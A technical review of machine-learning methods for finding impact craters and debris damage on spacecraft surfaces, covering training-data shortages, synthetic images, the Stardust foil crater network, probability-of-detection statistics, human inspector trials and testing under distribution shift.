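| Whole-image classification | One label per picture | One score per category | Close-ups of a known part |
| Box detection | A box around each mark | Boxes with scores | Station or satellite with familiar materials |
| Pixel segmentation | A traced outline of each mark | The shape and area of each mark | Measuring damage after finding it |
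| Change detection | An earlier image or model of the surface | Areas that have changed | A known station |
| Anomaly detection | Many images of undamaged surfaces | A map of unusual areas | A known station, or one of many identical satellites |

For the space station, change detection is the natural first step wherever an earlier image exists. It finds new marks, and a box detector or an analyst can then judge whether they look like impacts. An inspector visiting an unfamiliar satellite has no earlier image, so it has to rely on a detector trained on similar materials and can find only damage that is recognizable without a comparison. Its first visit can supply the reference for a second, for instance as a 3D model like the one Alfaro and colleagues build from their robotic arm's pictures. For satellites built in large series, pictures of undamaged ones can also serve as a reference.

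### The shortage of examples

NASA's records of impacts on returned space station hardware are the obvious training set, but Hyde and colleagues wrote in 2019 that only NASA had access to the database. It consisted mainly of spreadsheets, one for each inspected item. To turn a spreadsheet row into a training label, someone must match it to a photograph and mark the impact in the image.

The records also represent the station's surfaces unevenly. Of the 1,407 impacts, 398 come from the Shuttle's cargo modules, which were mostly bare aluminium, the material that shows craters best. Another 270 come from Dragon capsules. Together these craft account for nearly half of the records but less than 1% of the exposure time. Solar arrays and radiators make up half of the station's surface, yet the 52 inspected items include no array panel or station radiator. A detector trained on these records would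 learn mostly from craters that are easy to see, on surfaces that cover little of the station.

The 380 tagged records in the station's photograph database include arrays and radiators, but they are few to divide among several materials and many lighting conditions, especially after some are set aside for testing. A network also needs labelled examples of stains, scuffs and tool marks to learn to distinguish them from impacts. Photographs of marks that inspectors examine and reject are therefore valuable training material, if they are kept.

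Some impact photographs are public. ESA's *EPFA 2 Hirox Images* offers high-resolution pictures of impacts on Eureca, a satellite that the Shuttle brought back to Earth in 1993. *Impacts into metals targets at velocities greater than 1 km s−1* (Loft, Price and colleagues, 2013) announced an online archive with images and measurements of more than 200 metal plates from laboratory shots. These close-ups of hardware on the ground show what craters look like, but not how they would appear through a long lens in unfiltered sunlight.

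### Laboratory craters and NASA's trial

Laboratory shots are physically the best substitute, because the damage is real and the experimenters know exactly what caused it. They can also fire at materials missing from the records. But guns cannot match the fastest impacts, and experimenters prefer simple projectiles. *Whipple shield hypervelocity impact dataset* (Ryan, 2024) collects 1,135 shots at aluminium shields from more than 20 public sources, all using aluminium spheres. Real debris includes irregular pieces such as paint flakes and fragments of rocket stages. A network trained only on neat round craters could score ragged ones too low, and clean laboratory plates would not teach it to ignore stains that build up over years.

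In the 2024 NASA trial, Collins and Lear trained a network to identify "actual and simulated" impacts and perforations in exposed flat surfaces. They used fast-AI, a free software library that lets one person train a network in minutes. Training is fast because the library usually starts with a network that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from more than a million everyday photographs, replaces its last layers, and trains the result on the new pictures.

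Collins and Lear's trial is the most direct attempt so far to teach a network NASA's own inspection task, but it is hard to judge because they published it as an extended abstract with no accuracy figures, image count or breakdown of actual and simulated impacts. The simulated impacts could be shots from a laboratory gun or marks made in some other way. Collins and Lear call the goal modest and say other types of spacecraft surface will follow. A flat panel removes much of what makes the task difficult, such as folds in cloth and shadows from nearby equipment. The trial shows that NASA's specialists consider the idea worth pursuing and that training the network is now easy, but it gives no evidence about how many impacts the network would miss.

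### Rendered and pasted damage

A rendering program can produce any number of images with perfect labels, because the program itself sets what appears in each image and where. Wang describes two NASA networks, one trained on 100,000 rendered images of a treadmill part and the other on 1,000 of spacewalk tools, with varied backgrounds, clutter and lighting, and reports that both worked very well. Engineers have exact drawings of a treadmill part but not of future craters, so rendered craters will have only the rim shapes, depths and cracks that the programmer thought of.

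Pasting pictures of craters onto pictures of panels is simpler, but the network can learn to detect signs of the pasting instead of the damage. The shading inside a real crater matches the shading on the bolts around it, whereas a crater pasted at a random angle often appears to be lit from the wrong side. The network can learn to look for that mismatch, or for the faint seam around the pasted patch. It will then do very well on other pasted images but may miss real craters, which have neither.

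Sam and colleagues tried pasting on a large scale, though with whole spacecraft instead of craters. They more than doubled a training set of 21,515 images by adding 31,000 composites, many of them made by placing cut-out spacecraft on new backgrounds. Neither network improved. One's overlap score fell from 0.9292 to 0.9269, and the other's from 0.9287 to 0.9274. The scores may not be directly comparable, because the paper describes the test images in two ways, once with 2,000 composites added and once with none.

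A compromise between computer-generated images and photographs of real spacecraft is to photograph physical models under a lamp that imitates the Sun, a form of hardware-in-the-loop testing. *Bridging the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Spacecraft Recognition* (2025) reports that adding these photographs to computer-generated images substantially improved recognition of spacecraft in real images. Photographing models fitted with panels damaged in an impact laboratory might similarly improve damage detection.

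### Generated images and the Tsinghua study

A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes new training images from existing ones. Its generator produces images, and its discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training improves each in turn until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. *An Intelligent Inspection Method for Spacecraft Surface Damage* (Liu, Fang and Wang, 2024) describes a GAN built at Tsinghua University that learns texture from a single image and generates many similar ones. A YOLO network then finds damage in the expanded collection.

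Generating variations of real photographs enlarges the training set without adding much information. A thousand variations of one photograph still show roughly the same crater in roughly the same material and light, and if the generator blurs the rim, the detector learns that craters have blurred rims. Testing also becomes unreliable if variations of one photograph end up in both the training and test sets, because the detector is then partly tested on near-copies of images it was trained on. Valluri and Riviere guarded against a similar problem with their rendered patches by assigning whole orbits, rather than single patches, to training or testing. The equivalent here would be to keep a photograph and all its generated variations in the same set.

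Liu and colleagues compared four detectors. YOLOv5 scored highest, with an mAP0.5 of 67.0 at 37 images per second, followed by Mask R-CNN with 62.7 at 20 images per second. YOLOv3 reached 54.4 and Faster R-CNN 50.1. The study also uses NEU-CLS, a public collection of images of steel defects, such as scratches and scale pressed in by rollers. Whether the 67.0 came from images generated from a few photographs or from images of steel, it is not an estimate of how well the detector would perform on new photographs of impacts. The ranking is a little more useful, since it suggests that a fast one-pass detector need not be less accurate than a slower one.

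### Borrowing from scratches

Steel defects illustrate the general difficulty of transferring a network trained on other datasets. The early layers carry over well because edges and spots look much the same everywhere. The later layers learn what counts as a defect, which on rolled steel is often a long scratch or a rough patch under even factory lighting. An impact crater in sunlight looks quite different. A scratch on a spacecraft is most likely a handling mark, so a detector trained to flag scratches would flag the marks that MMOD inspectors try to rule out.

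The same objection applies to *Intelligent detection of spacecraft micro-damage based on multi-scale vision transformer* (Ma and Han, 2025). A transformer cuts the image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should influence the others, so it can use distant parts of the image from the start. Ma and Han's version has one branch for the overall scene, another for fine local detail, and a module that concentrates on the areas that stand out. It processed 25 images per second and beat YOLOv8 and DETR, an earlier transformer-based detector, by up to 2.2% on measures including sensitivity.

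The "damage" consisted of contaminants and scratches on metal housings. The images came from Spacecraft-DS, a dataset made with hardware-in-the-loop photography for recognising the main components of spacecraft. So the design is promising for small marks, but the study did not test it on impacts. The gain of 2.2 percentage points is also small. In a test with 200 marks, it would be four or five marks, and a different choice of test images could easily produce a difference that size.

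Other sensors may help where photographs show too little. In *Anti-conflict fusion diagnosis of spacecraft damage*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) fed infrared images and vibration signals into a two-part transformer that estimates its own uncertainty and gives less weight to the less reliable source. It identified 92.9% of very small cracks, compared with 82.1% from vibration alone. A visible-light camera can miss such cracks entirely. However, the method needs a vibration sensor on the structure, which an inspector cannot add to someone else's satellite.

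### Large datasets of spacecraft, and general models

The largest dataset in this area, Sam and colleagues' SWiM (Spacecraft With Masks), does not solve the shortage. The paper cites the damage that spacecraft suffer in orbit as motivation, but the labels on its 63,917 images outline the whole spacecraft and mark no damage. Small YOLO networks trained on it reached a Dice score of about 0.93, where the score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, and 1 is a perfect match. The networks took 0.44 to 0.59 seconds per image on three processor cores with 3 gigabytes of memory, tight limits chosen to imitate an inspector spacecraft's computer.

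A high Dice score for outlines does not measure how well a network finds craters. If a spacecraft covers 100,000 pixels and has a hole 25 pixels wide, an outline that ignores the hole still scores 0.998. Most of the pictures were also taken from too far away to show such damage. In the source of most of the original images, the spacecraft usually covers less than a tenth of the frame. At the network's input size, a square satellite four metres wide would then span at most about 200 pixels, or 20 mm per pixel. The outlines could still help as a first step, by separating the spacecraft from the Earth behind it and showing where to point a longer lens. At half a second per image, the network would take 35 seconds to process the 70 tiles of one large photograph, which is acceptable for a routine survey but slow for an inspection spacecraft drifting past its target.

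General models that connect images with language could avoid much of this training. Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection*, tested SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a written prompt describes. Sending a new prompt to a spacecraft could take only a few bytes, whereas new weights might take gigabytes. On 129 images of satellites, with no training on spacecraft, SAM3's average precision under the half-overlap rule was 63.9 out of 100 for spacecraft bodies and 59.8 for solar arrays, but only 22.1 for antennas and 8.1 for thrusters.

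Adding the part's location to the prompt, as in "extending from the spacecraft", raised the solar-array score from 36.7 to 58.0 in trials on a separate set of images. Welsh and colleagues did not test prompts for damage, and their results give little reason to expect that "impact crater" would work without further training. A crater is usually much smaller than a thruster and has no fixed location for a prompt to describe.

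General models may be more useful for preparing training data. In *Annotation Free Spacecraft Detection and Segmentation using Vision Language Models*, Hicsonmez, Sosa and colleagues (2026) used a general model to label a small set of real images, then trained compact networks on those labels. Despite errors in the labels, the compact networks did substantially better than the general model alone. Those networks were trained to find whole spacecraft. For impacts, an analyst would still have to check the labels, because if the general model mistook rivets for craters, every network trained on its labels would learn the same mistake.

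## Measuring the network against human inspectors

No published trial appears to have compared a network with trained inspectors on the same photographs of a spacecraft's exterior. The NASA project that Collins and Lear began is the most likely source of such a trial. ASME's *Proceedings of the 17th Hypervelocity Impact Symposium* (2025) lists a paper on the project by Collins, Lear and Kenton Fisher, but the abstract mentions no test against analysts.

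The closest evidence is a 2021 study in which Jaeger and colleagues compared their network for finding dust craters on spacecraft foil with volunteers doing the same search. The craters came from real hypervelocity impacts, but the images were taken with an electron microscope and showed a single material, so the accuracy figures don't apply to photographs of a space station. The study is more useful for showing how a network trained on artificial examples performed on real craters.

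### Craters on the Stardust foils

NASA's Stardust mission returned to Earth in 2006 with dust from a comet and from interstellar space. Some of the dust had left craters in strips of aluminium foil in the collector. The craters from interstellar dust are usually less than a micrometre across, thousands of times smaller than the damage people spot from the station's windows. In the microscope images they spanned about 5 to 25 pixels, the same as a 1 to 5 mm hole would in the long-lens example.

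Very few real craters were available for training. The team gathered 97 laboratory craters, 44 from earlier work and 53 that it made by firing tiny silica beads and ground minerals at foil at 6 kilometres per second. It cut out each crater by hand with a soft-edged brush, then rotated, resized and slightly stretched the cut-outs and pasted them onto pictures of blank foil. This produced about 30,000 synthetic images, or about 300 per crater. The team trained the network on a third of them, along with a similar number of blank images, and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

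Jaeger and colleagues mainly wanted to spare people from looking at blank foil, so they made false alarms expensive. During training, a false positive counted ten times as much as a miss. This changes what the scores mean. If an image has a probability p of containing a crater, the score that minimises the average loss is no longer p but

score = p ÷ (p + 10 × (1 − p))

An image with a 50% chance of containing a crater should therefore score 0.09 instead of 0.5. A score of 0.5 should correspond to a probability of about 91%.

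The main test used 0.5 as the cut-off. It included 500 blank images, 500 images with synthetic craters, and 27 images of real craters that specialists had verified by closer study. The team compared three versions of the network:

| | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training images | 6,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Full-size training images | 2,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Specificity on blank images | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
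| Sensitivity on synthetic craters | 96.6% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Real craters found | 6 of 27 | 6 of 27 | 18 of 27 |

V4 missed about one synthetic crater in 500 but a third of the real ones. With only 27 real craters, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 83%, and even the top of that range is far below the synthetic score. The test may also overstate the network's sensitivity, because it included only real craters that people or earlier software had already found.

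The differences between the versions suggest that the variety of craters in the training images mattered more than the number of images. V2 and V3 learned from pictures that the volunteer project had made to check its volunteers, using only a few craters, most of them round. V3 had ten times as many full-size training images as V2 and did better on blank and synthetic images, but it found no more real craters. V4 had the same number of images as V3 but a much wider variety of craters, and it found three times as many real ones.

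Jaeger and colleagues thought the most likely explanation for the remaining gap was that 97 craters were too few, since variations of a crater cannot replace new ones. Stretching and resizing might also have made the craters unrealistic, but they thought this unlikely because the changes were modest and the results looked right.

Pasting also left the synthetic craters slightly mismatched with the foil around them, because the microscope's focus was distorted differently in the crater and background pictures. The team expected this to cause only a slight bias and planned to correct it. The synthetic test could not reveal the problem, because the team had made the test images the same way as the training images. The tenfold penalty probably made the network miss some real craters too, since a faint or odd-looking one could easily fall short of the 91% that a score of 0.5 implies.

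Newer networks may well find more of the 27 craters. They would still need to be tested on real craters, because V4's score on synthetic data did not indicate that it would miss so many.

### The network and the volunteers

More than 30,000 people have joined the volunteer project, Stardust@home, to look at the foil images on a website. Between 2015 and 2018, volunteers viewed about 1,200 images a day. At that pace, one pass through the collection's 424,000 images takes roughly 353 days. The network took about an hour for the same task on one consumer graphics card. An older program, which compared each image with a set of known craters, needed about four minutes per image on one processor core. It found 8 of 25 real craters and raised one to three false alarms in most images.

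For the actual search, the team lowered the cut-off to 0.01 and kept any image that at least one of the three versions scored above it. By the formula above, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 9%, so this rule discards far fewer doubtful images than the one in the main test. It removed 96% of the images and left about 15,000, which volunteers working at the old pace could view in under two weeks.

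Nobody knows how many craters were in the 96% that the network filtered out. Jaeger and colleagues report the result for the 27 real craters only at a cut-off of 0.5, but the filtering used a cut-off of 0.01. Anyone who uses a network to filter photographs for analysts should measure its sensitivity at the cut-off they will use.

The search also found about 40 promising candidates that had gone unnoticed. Four volunteers had viewed one of them, and all rejected it. It could be a crater they missed or a flaw in the foil they correctly rejected. The team still had to examine the candidates more closely to find out.

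The network's scores tended to be higher for images in which more volunteers had reported a crater. This is only weak evidence of accuracy, because people and the network can make the same mistakes. For V2 and V3, some of the agreement was expected because the team had used the volunteers' answers to choose the training images. The comparison therefore shows that the network was much faster, but not that it was more accurate. It also used volunteers rather than NASA's image analysts, who might have done better.

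Jaeger and colleagues intended to keep people in the search because craters are so rare on the foil that even a near-perfect network would flag mostly images without any. People can also use common sense to judge an odd-looking feature that a network trained on a narrow set of examples may misclassify. So the team used the network to discard images and left the volunteers to search the rest.

### How many marks a test needs

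A single sensitivity figure depends heavily on the marks in the test. A detector that finds every 10 mm hole but no 1 mm holes scores 90% if nine-tenths of the holes are large, and 10% if nine-tenths are small. Engineers who test inspection methods therefore measure the probability of detection (POD) as a function of flaw size. *The probability of detection for structural health monitoring systems* (2015) describes how the US Air Force uses POD to quantify the sensitivity of its airframe inspections.

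When a test records only hits and misses, engineers commonly fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ ln a)))

Here a is the size of the flaw, and the fit determines b₀ and b₁. Suppose an inspector finds half of all 2 mm craters and 90% of 4 mm craters. With a in millimetres, b₀ is −2.20 and b₁ is 3.17. On the same curve, the inspector would find 10% of 1 mm craters and about 99% of 8 mm craters.

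The best estimate of the size found 90% of the time is therefore 4 mm. But another set of test craters would have given a slightly different curve, so engineers also calculate a 95% lower confidence limit for the curve. The size at which that limit reaches 90% is called the 90/95 size. Engineers can be 95% confident that inspectors find craters of this size at least 90% of the time, though an inspector may still miss up to one in ten. In this example the 90/95 size might be 5 mm, and it would move closer to 4 mm if the test included more craters.

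The smallest test that can show 90/95 performance at a single flaw size has 29 flaws, and the inspector must find them all. If the true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%, just under the 5% that 95% confidence allows. With 28 flaws, the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high.

One miss raises the requirement to 46 flaws. The chance of at most one miss in 46 trials is 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 0.048. Two misses raise the requirement to 61 flaws. Testers have to choose the number of flaws beforehand, because someone who keeps adding flaws until the result looks good can eventually pass a poor detector.

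Even finding all 27 real Stardust craters would not have shown 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence. A detector with 90% sensitivity has a 0.058 chance of finding all 27, so a perfect score would have shown only that sensitivity was at least 89.5%. This calculation also assumes that all 27 craters were equally hard to find, though they differed in size and shape.

POD should be reported with a false-alarm figure, because a detector that flags every patch of every image has a POD of 100% at all damage sizes but is useless. Lowering any detector's cut-off tends to raise both its POD and its number of false alarms.

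One robot project has already adopted the 90/95 standard for debris damage. *Design of a Modular Mobile Inspection and Maintenance Robot* (Wang, Post and Deremetz, 2025) describes an inspection module for STARFAB, a European project to demonstrate on the ground how an automated warehouse in orbit could work. Robotic arms would carry the module around the warehouse to inspect stored parts, visiting spacecraft and the warehouse itself. Its requirements include detecting debris damage as small as 0.6 mm across, achieving a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence, and working at distances of 0.2 to 2 metres.

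This is a target, and the paper reports no detection results. The complete prototype had not yet been tested, and the project planned a demonstration for mid-2026. The target looks difficult to meet at 2 metres with the prototype's colour cameras, which are a type made for hobby computers. With the standard lens, each pixel covers about 0.06 mm at the near end of the range and 0.6 mm at the far end, so the smallest damage would be ten pixels across at the near end but only one at the far end. The module also has a 3D scanner, which projects patterns of light and may help at close range. Proving that the system meets the requirement would take a test on at least 29 marks of about 0.6 mm, and the results should state the distance.

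### How reliable the human inspectors are

People have searched spacecraft surfaces for decades, but the published figures mostly show how many of their finds were real and seldom how much damage they missed. In *Meteoroid and Debris Impacts on the WF/PC I Radiator*, Humes and Kinard describe the inspection of a radiator that spent 3.6 years on the Hubble Space Telescope. Staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center first surveyed it with theodolites, telescopes that measure angles, and listed 100 possible impacts. Humes then examined 72 of those sites under a microscope and found 53 impacts, 18 sticky deposits or scrapes in the paint, and one site with nothing there.

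That is a precision of 74%, close to the 76% that inspectors achieved on the cloth cover from the station's docking port. The agreement may be partly luck, since Humes checked all the larger sites but only half of the smallest. Both figures come from people who examined the hardware in person.

Humes and Kinard thought the survey had found essentially all the craters that reached the aluminium, the smallest of them 0.27 mm across, but expected it to have missed impacts that marked the paint without flaking it off. Their microscope work could not confirm that the survey had found nearly all the craters, because it covered sites already on the survey's list. Surveys from photographs have the same limitation. Orbital Debris Quarterly News (2002) reports that analysts found 571 impact features in 99 pictures of Hubble taken from a Space Shuttle in 1999, but their sensitivity cannot be calculated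 from that count.

Nuclear inspectors have gone further by testing people on flaws whose positions the testers knew. *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018) describes a blind trial for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in which five teams from commercial inspection companies looked for cracks with underwater cameras, as they do inside reactors. Each team examined the same 44 steel and ceramic plates, which contained 85 cracks and 81 areas with scratches or grinding marks that could distract the inspectors. The cracks were substitutes for reactor damage and look little like impact craters, but finding a small flaw among harmless marks through a camera is a similar task.

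A crack's opening width affected detection much more than its length. The researchers concluded that inspectors depend on the contrast the opening produces. Cracks were also hard to find among scratches and along weld edges, where shadows fall. On a spacecraft, a crater's diameter may likewise be a poor guide to how easily people find it. A small pit with flaked paint around it on a radiator may be easier to see than a larger pit in flat light. A POD curve based on diameter therefore needs separate results for each material and lighting condition.

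The five teams also differed in how accurately they recorded the positions of cracks, although all were qualified and used similar procedures and equipment. One team recorded more than half of the cracks in the ceramic plates in the wrong place, while two teams made no such errors on those plates. The researchers corrected 28 wrong positions across the teams before scoring detection. A network that outperformed one of these teams might not outperform another.

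An earlier pilot test suggested that experience mattered. One team without an experienced analyst used a high-definition camera and found many of the cracks, but it also raised many false alarms. Another team's results improved in its last round, when it used a high-definition camera, but by then it had already seen the plates several times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the camera or the practice was responsible, so they let each team take the main test only once.

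In a later round, a second analyst's review appeared to reduce false alarms, although the researchers had not designed the trial to measure the full benefit of teamwork. This supports NASA's existing practice of having several specialists examine a suspicious mark. It also means that comparing a network with a single analyst would set a lower standard than comparing it with the real inspection team.

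The NRC figures are a baseline for good conditions. The researchers left out surface deposits, moving water and awkward access, which could affect results inside a reactor. Aviation researchers have tried to include more of the working environment. AANC, a US centre that evaluates aircraft inspection methods, designed an experiment to produce POD curves for inspectors who check aircraft skin joints with eddy currents, electric currents that a crack disturbs. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* describes the experiment, which includes human factors because earlier POD studies had not fully addressed them.

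Nobody appears to have published how far an analyst's sensitivity to damage falls after hours of looking at images of nearly identical spacecraft panels. A network doesn't tire, which could be one of its main advantages over human inspectors, but a trial made up of short sessions with rested analysts would not show it.

### A fair trial

A trial that could settle the matter would compare analysts working alone, the network alone, and analysts using the network. All three need the same images at the same quality. In the NRC pilot, video compression appeared to make recorded footage less clear than the live picture, especially on surfaces with little texture, and a spacecraft's white radiator has very little texture. The trial should therefore use images as they arrive on the ground, or as the onboard computer receives them if the network will run there. If analysts normally compare a new picture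 with an older one, the trial should give the older one to both the analysts and any change-detection network.

Time limits in the test should match those in real inspections. Analysts should have the same time per image with and without the network, since any improvement could otherwise come from looking longer. The network should meet the same deadline on the computer it will use in service.

The comparison needs a record of the real craters that doesn't depend on the analysts or the network. If the analysts' joint opinion counted as the truth, any real crater that only the network found would count as a false alarm. Laboratory panels avoid this problem because the experimenters know where every crater is. The experimenters can add scratches, tool marks and stains as distractions, as the NRC trial did, and photograph the panels from realistic distances under a lamp that imitates the Sun.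 Most of the pictures should show no impact, since people who expect damage in half the pictures may search differently from people who rarely see any.

The real impacts come from returned hardware. The marks that Hyde and colleagues confirmed on Dragon capsules are already reliably labeled, but reentry changes the surface, so pictures taken after landing don't show what a camera would have seen in orbit.

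A second Hubble radiator is better suited to this comparison. NASA Orbital Debris Program Office's *Hubble Space Telescope Wide Field Planetary Camera 2 Radiator* shows the impacts that people identified in photographs from a 2002 servicing mission and the new ones they identified in photographs from 2009. Astronauts brought the radiator back in May 2009, and specialists spent six weeks that summer examining it in a clean room. Researchers could give the original photographs to analysts and a network, then score both against the clean-room records. This would measure what people miss in pictures taken in orbit, at least for one painted surface of 2.2 by 0.8 metres. NASA has published a photograph with the impacts circled, so the trial would have to exclude analysts who remember it and networks trained on it.

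The half-overlap scoring rule common in image research would penalise people for drawing careless boxes around tiny craters. The NRC researchers instead counted a crack as found if the reported position was within 10 mm of the true one. A spacecraft trial could set a tolerance in advance and ask everyone to mark the centre of the damage. The team must also fix the network's cut-off before the trial, because choosing it afterwards would mean tuning it to the answers.

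Results need splitting by crater size, material and lighting, which quickly increases the number of craters required. Showing 90/95 performance at one critical size on five materials takes at least 145 craters, 29 on each, with no misses. Each lighting condition doesn't need its own set of craters, since experimenters can photograph the same crater under several lamp positions. But 29 pictures of one crater don't count as 29 craters, because whatever makes that crater easy or hard to find affects every picture. The test craters must also be new to the network.

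Because everyone searches the same images, the trial can compare results crater by crater. Suppose it contains 100 craters and produces these invented results:

| | Analysts found it | Analysts missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Network found it | 70 | 12 |
| Network missed it | 4 | 14 |

Of 100 craters, the network found 82 and the analysts found 74. Only the 16 craters that one found and the other missed help show which is better, and the network found 12 of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time, so an eight-point lead on 100 craters is not quite enough to show that the network is better. The same comparison is needed on undamaged images, because the network might have found its extra craters by flagging far more shadows as damage.

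The network and the analysts working alone found 86 craters between them, so the third arm, in which analysts use the network, is worth running. These analysts could in principle find all 86, but they may dismiss some of the network's correct flags or search less carefully where it has flagged nothing. Analysts working alone found four of the 18 craters that the network missed, so if analysts using the network find only one of those 18, the network has probably made them search less carefully.

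No analyst should see the same image twice, because a remembered crater is easy to find. Each analyst can search half of the images with the network and half without it, with the halves swapped between two groups. Several analysts should take part so that the results show how much they differ. Sessions should last a normal working day, with the images in random order, so that researchers can measure fatigue by comparing the first hour with the last.

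## Testing under new lighting, new materials and failing hardware

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network is trained on and those it processes in use. A damage detector in orbit would face several shifts at once, because the spacecraft, sunlight and camera could all differ from those used for its training images. Conditions also keep changing as materials age and radiation damages the electronics. A good score on images from the same collection as the training images gives little idea of how far the detector's accuracy will fall in orbit.

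### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers often split a collection of images at random, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Frames of one crater taken seconds apart then end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the score, as generated variations of one photograph would. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, describes the same problem. Each passing animal triggers a burst of nearly identical frames, and a fixed camera photographs the same background for months, as a camera on a solar array wing would.

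This overlap can affect most of a test set. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of discarded data-centre hardware, a random split left 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split reduced that to zero. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) measured the effect on classifying leukaemia images, using AUROC, the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one. One model's AUROC fell from 0.920 with a random split to 0.880 when all of a patient's images stayed on the same side. Of 30 waste-sorting studies reviewed in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), 20 split the images without any grouping and nine did not describe their split.

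Grouping removes near-copies, but the test images may still share the training images' lighting and camera. A network can score much lower when these change, as Meni, Mahendrakar and colleagues (2024) found in *Taking a PEEK into YOLOv5 for Satellite Component Recognition*. They collected 1,231 mostly computer-generated pictures of satellites and trained YOLO networks to find solar panels, antennas, thrusters and bodies. Their chosen network had an mAP0.5 of 58.7 on a random fifth of the collection, but 37.7 on 1,800 video frames of a satellite mock-up in a darkened laboratory. In one frame it marked a table as a solar panel. Two YOLO versions had scored highest on the computer-generated test images, and only the laboratory test revealed that one of them worked much better on unfamiliar satellites.

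### Holding out whole conditions

A better test uses conditions that never appeared in training. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and other applied research, advises choosing which data to hold out based on what is claimed about the model's later use. If a detector is supposed to work with new cameras, for example, the test needs images from cameras that supplied no training images.

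For impact damage, the team would record the material, Sun angle, camera, spacecraft and mission of every image. It could then train the model on aluminium, cloth, radiators and heat shields, test it on solar cells, and repeat this with each material held out in turn. For lighting, the team should hold out a whole range of Sun angles, such as everything below 20 degrees. Holding out scattered angles would make the test too easy, since a crater lit at 15 degrees looks much the same at 14 or 16. Changing one condition at a time helps identify the cause of a failure. A new mission changes many conditions at once, so the team also needs a final test in which the spacecraft, camera and lighting are all new.

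Two crack-detection papers show a weaker and a stronger test of whether a detector works on new materials. *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) trained a network on concrete, asphalt, ceramic, masonry and steel, then tested it on new images of mostly the same materials, drawn from three other datasets of roads, facades and concrete. *Coarse-to-fine crack cue for robust crack detection* (2025) trained only on pavement and included stone among its test surfaces, which is closer to testing whether a detector trained on aluminium would work on a spacecraft radiator.

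Testing on one held-out spacecraft isn't enough, because some are much harder than others. *GABI* (2026) trained a network to outline spacecraft bodies and solar panels in rendered images of ten spacecraft. With all ten in the training set, it scored 76.1 out of 100 for panels. The researchers then removed two spacecraft from training. The network scored 74.4 on the panels of one, Proba3ocs, but 24.3 on those of the other, Soho. Soho's panels have an unusual glow, and the dataset labels them as panels on only one side, so part of the drop may come from the labels. Even so, a team that had held out only Proba3ocs would have concluded that a new spacecraft hardly affects the score.

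### What SPEED+ shows

SPEED+, a dataset from Stanford University and the European Space Agency, is the best-studied case of distribution shift in spacecraft images. Its task is to estimate a satellite's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera), not to find damage. The dataset contains 59,960 rendered images of Tango, a real satellite, for training and validation, and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a mock-up for testing. Of the photographs, 6,740 "lightbox" images were lit by diffuse light similar to that reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 "sunlamp" images were lit by an arc lamp that simulates the Sun.

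*Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) tested a network called SPNv2. Its average rotation error was 0.99° on rendered images, 6.5° under the lightbox and 11.1° under the sunlamp. These results required heavy augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images so that the network sees more variety. When the researchers varied only brightness, contrast, blur and noise, the sunlamp error was about 61°. Erasing random patches as well raised the error to 75°. Adding artificial Sun flares reduced it to 28°, and randomising the satellite's texture reduced it to 12°.

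Later networks have closed much of the gap:

| Network | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error | Laboratory images used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPNv2 (2022) | 6.5° | 11.1° | No |
| Best competition entry for each light (2022) | 3.19° | 2.73° | Yes |
| EagerNet (2023) | 1.75° | 2.66° | No |
| FastPose-ViT (2025) | 12.3° | 18.3° | No |
| Church and Nikolian (2026) | 1.17° | 1.56° | No |

*FastPose-ViT* (2025) calculates the pose directly, while the more accurate methods find known points on the satellite and solve for the pose that fits them. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) reports the lowest errors. It adapts a general vision network with 840 million parameters and averages the predictions of three trained copies, each applied to four rotations of the image. The network received images already cropped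 around the satellite, while some competing methods had to locate the satellite first, so the comparison is not quite even.

The averages also leave out the worst lighting. Church and Nikolian's system still failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, often because they were almost black or full of glare. According to *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025), the makers of SPEED+ had already removed images with severe overexposure and glare.

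These results show that rendered training images can work well on laboratory photographs, at least for one known satellite. Damage detection is probably harder to transfer. Pose depends on corners and outlines spread across the whole satellite, so a network can still estimate it correctly when glare hides a panel, but the same glare can hide all the evidence of a crater a few pixels wide. The network in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to patches it rates as unreliable, such as highlights and shadows. A damage detector that did the same could ignore the patch that contains the damage.

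The best pose estimate is also not accurate enough to align pictures for change detection. A rotation error of 1.17° can shift a point one metre from the satellite's centre by 2 centimetres, or about 100 pixels in the long-lens example. The software would have to finish the alignment using details in the pictures.

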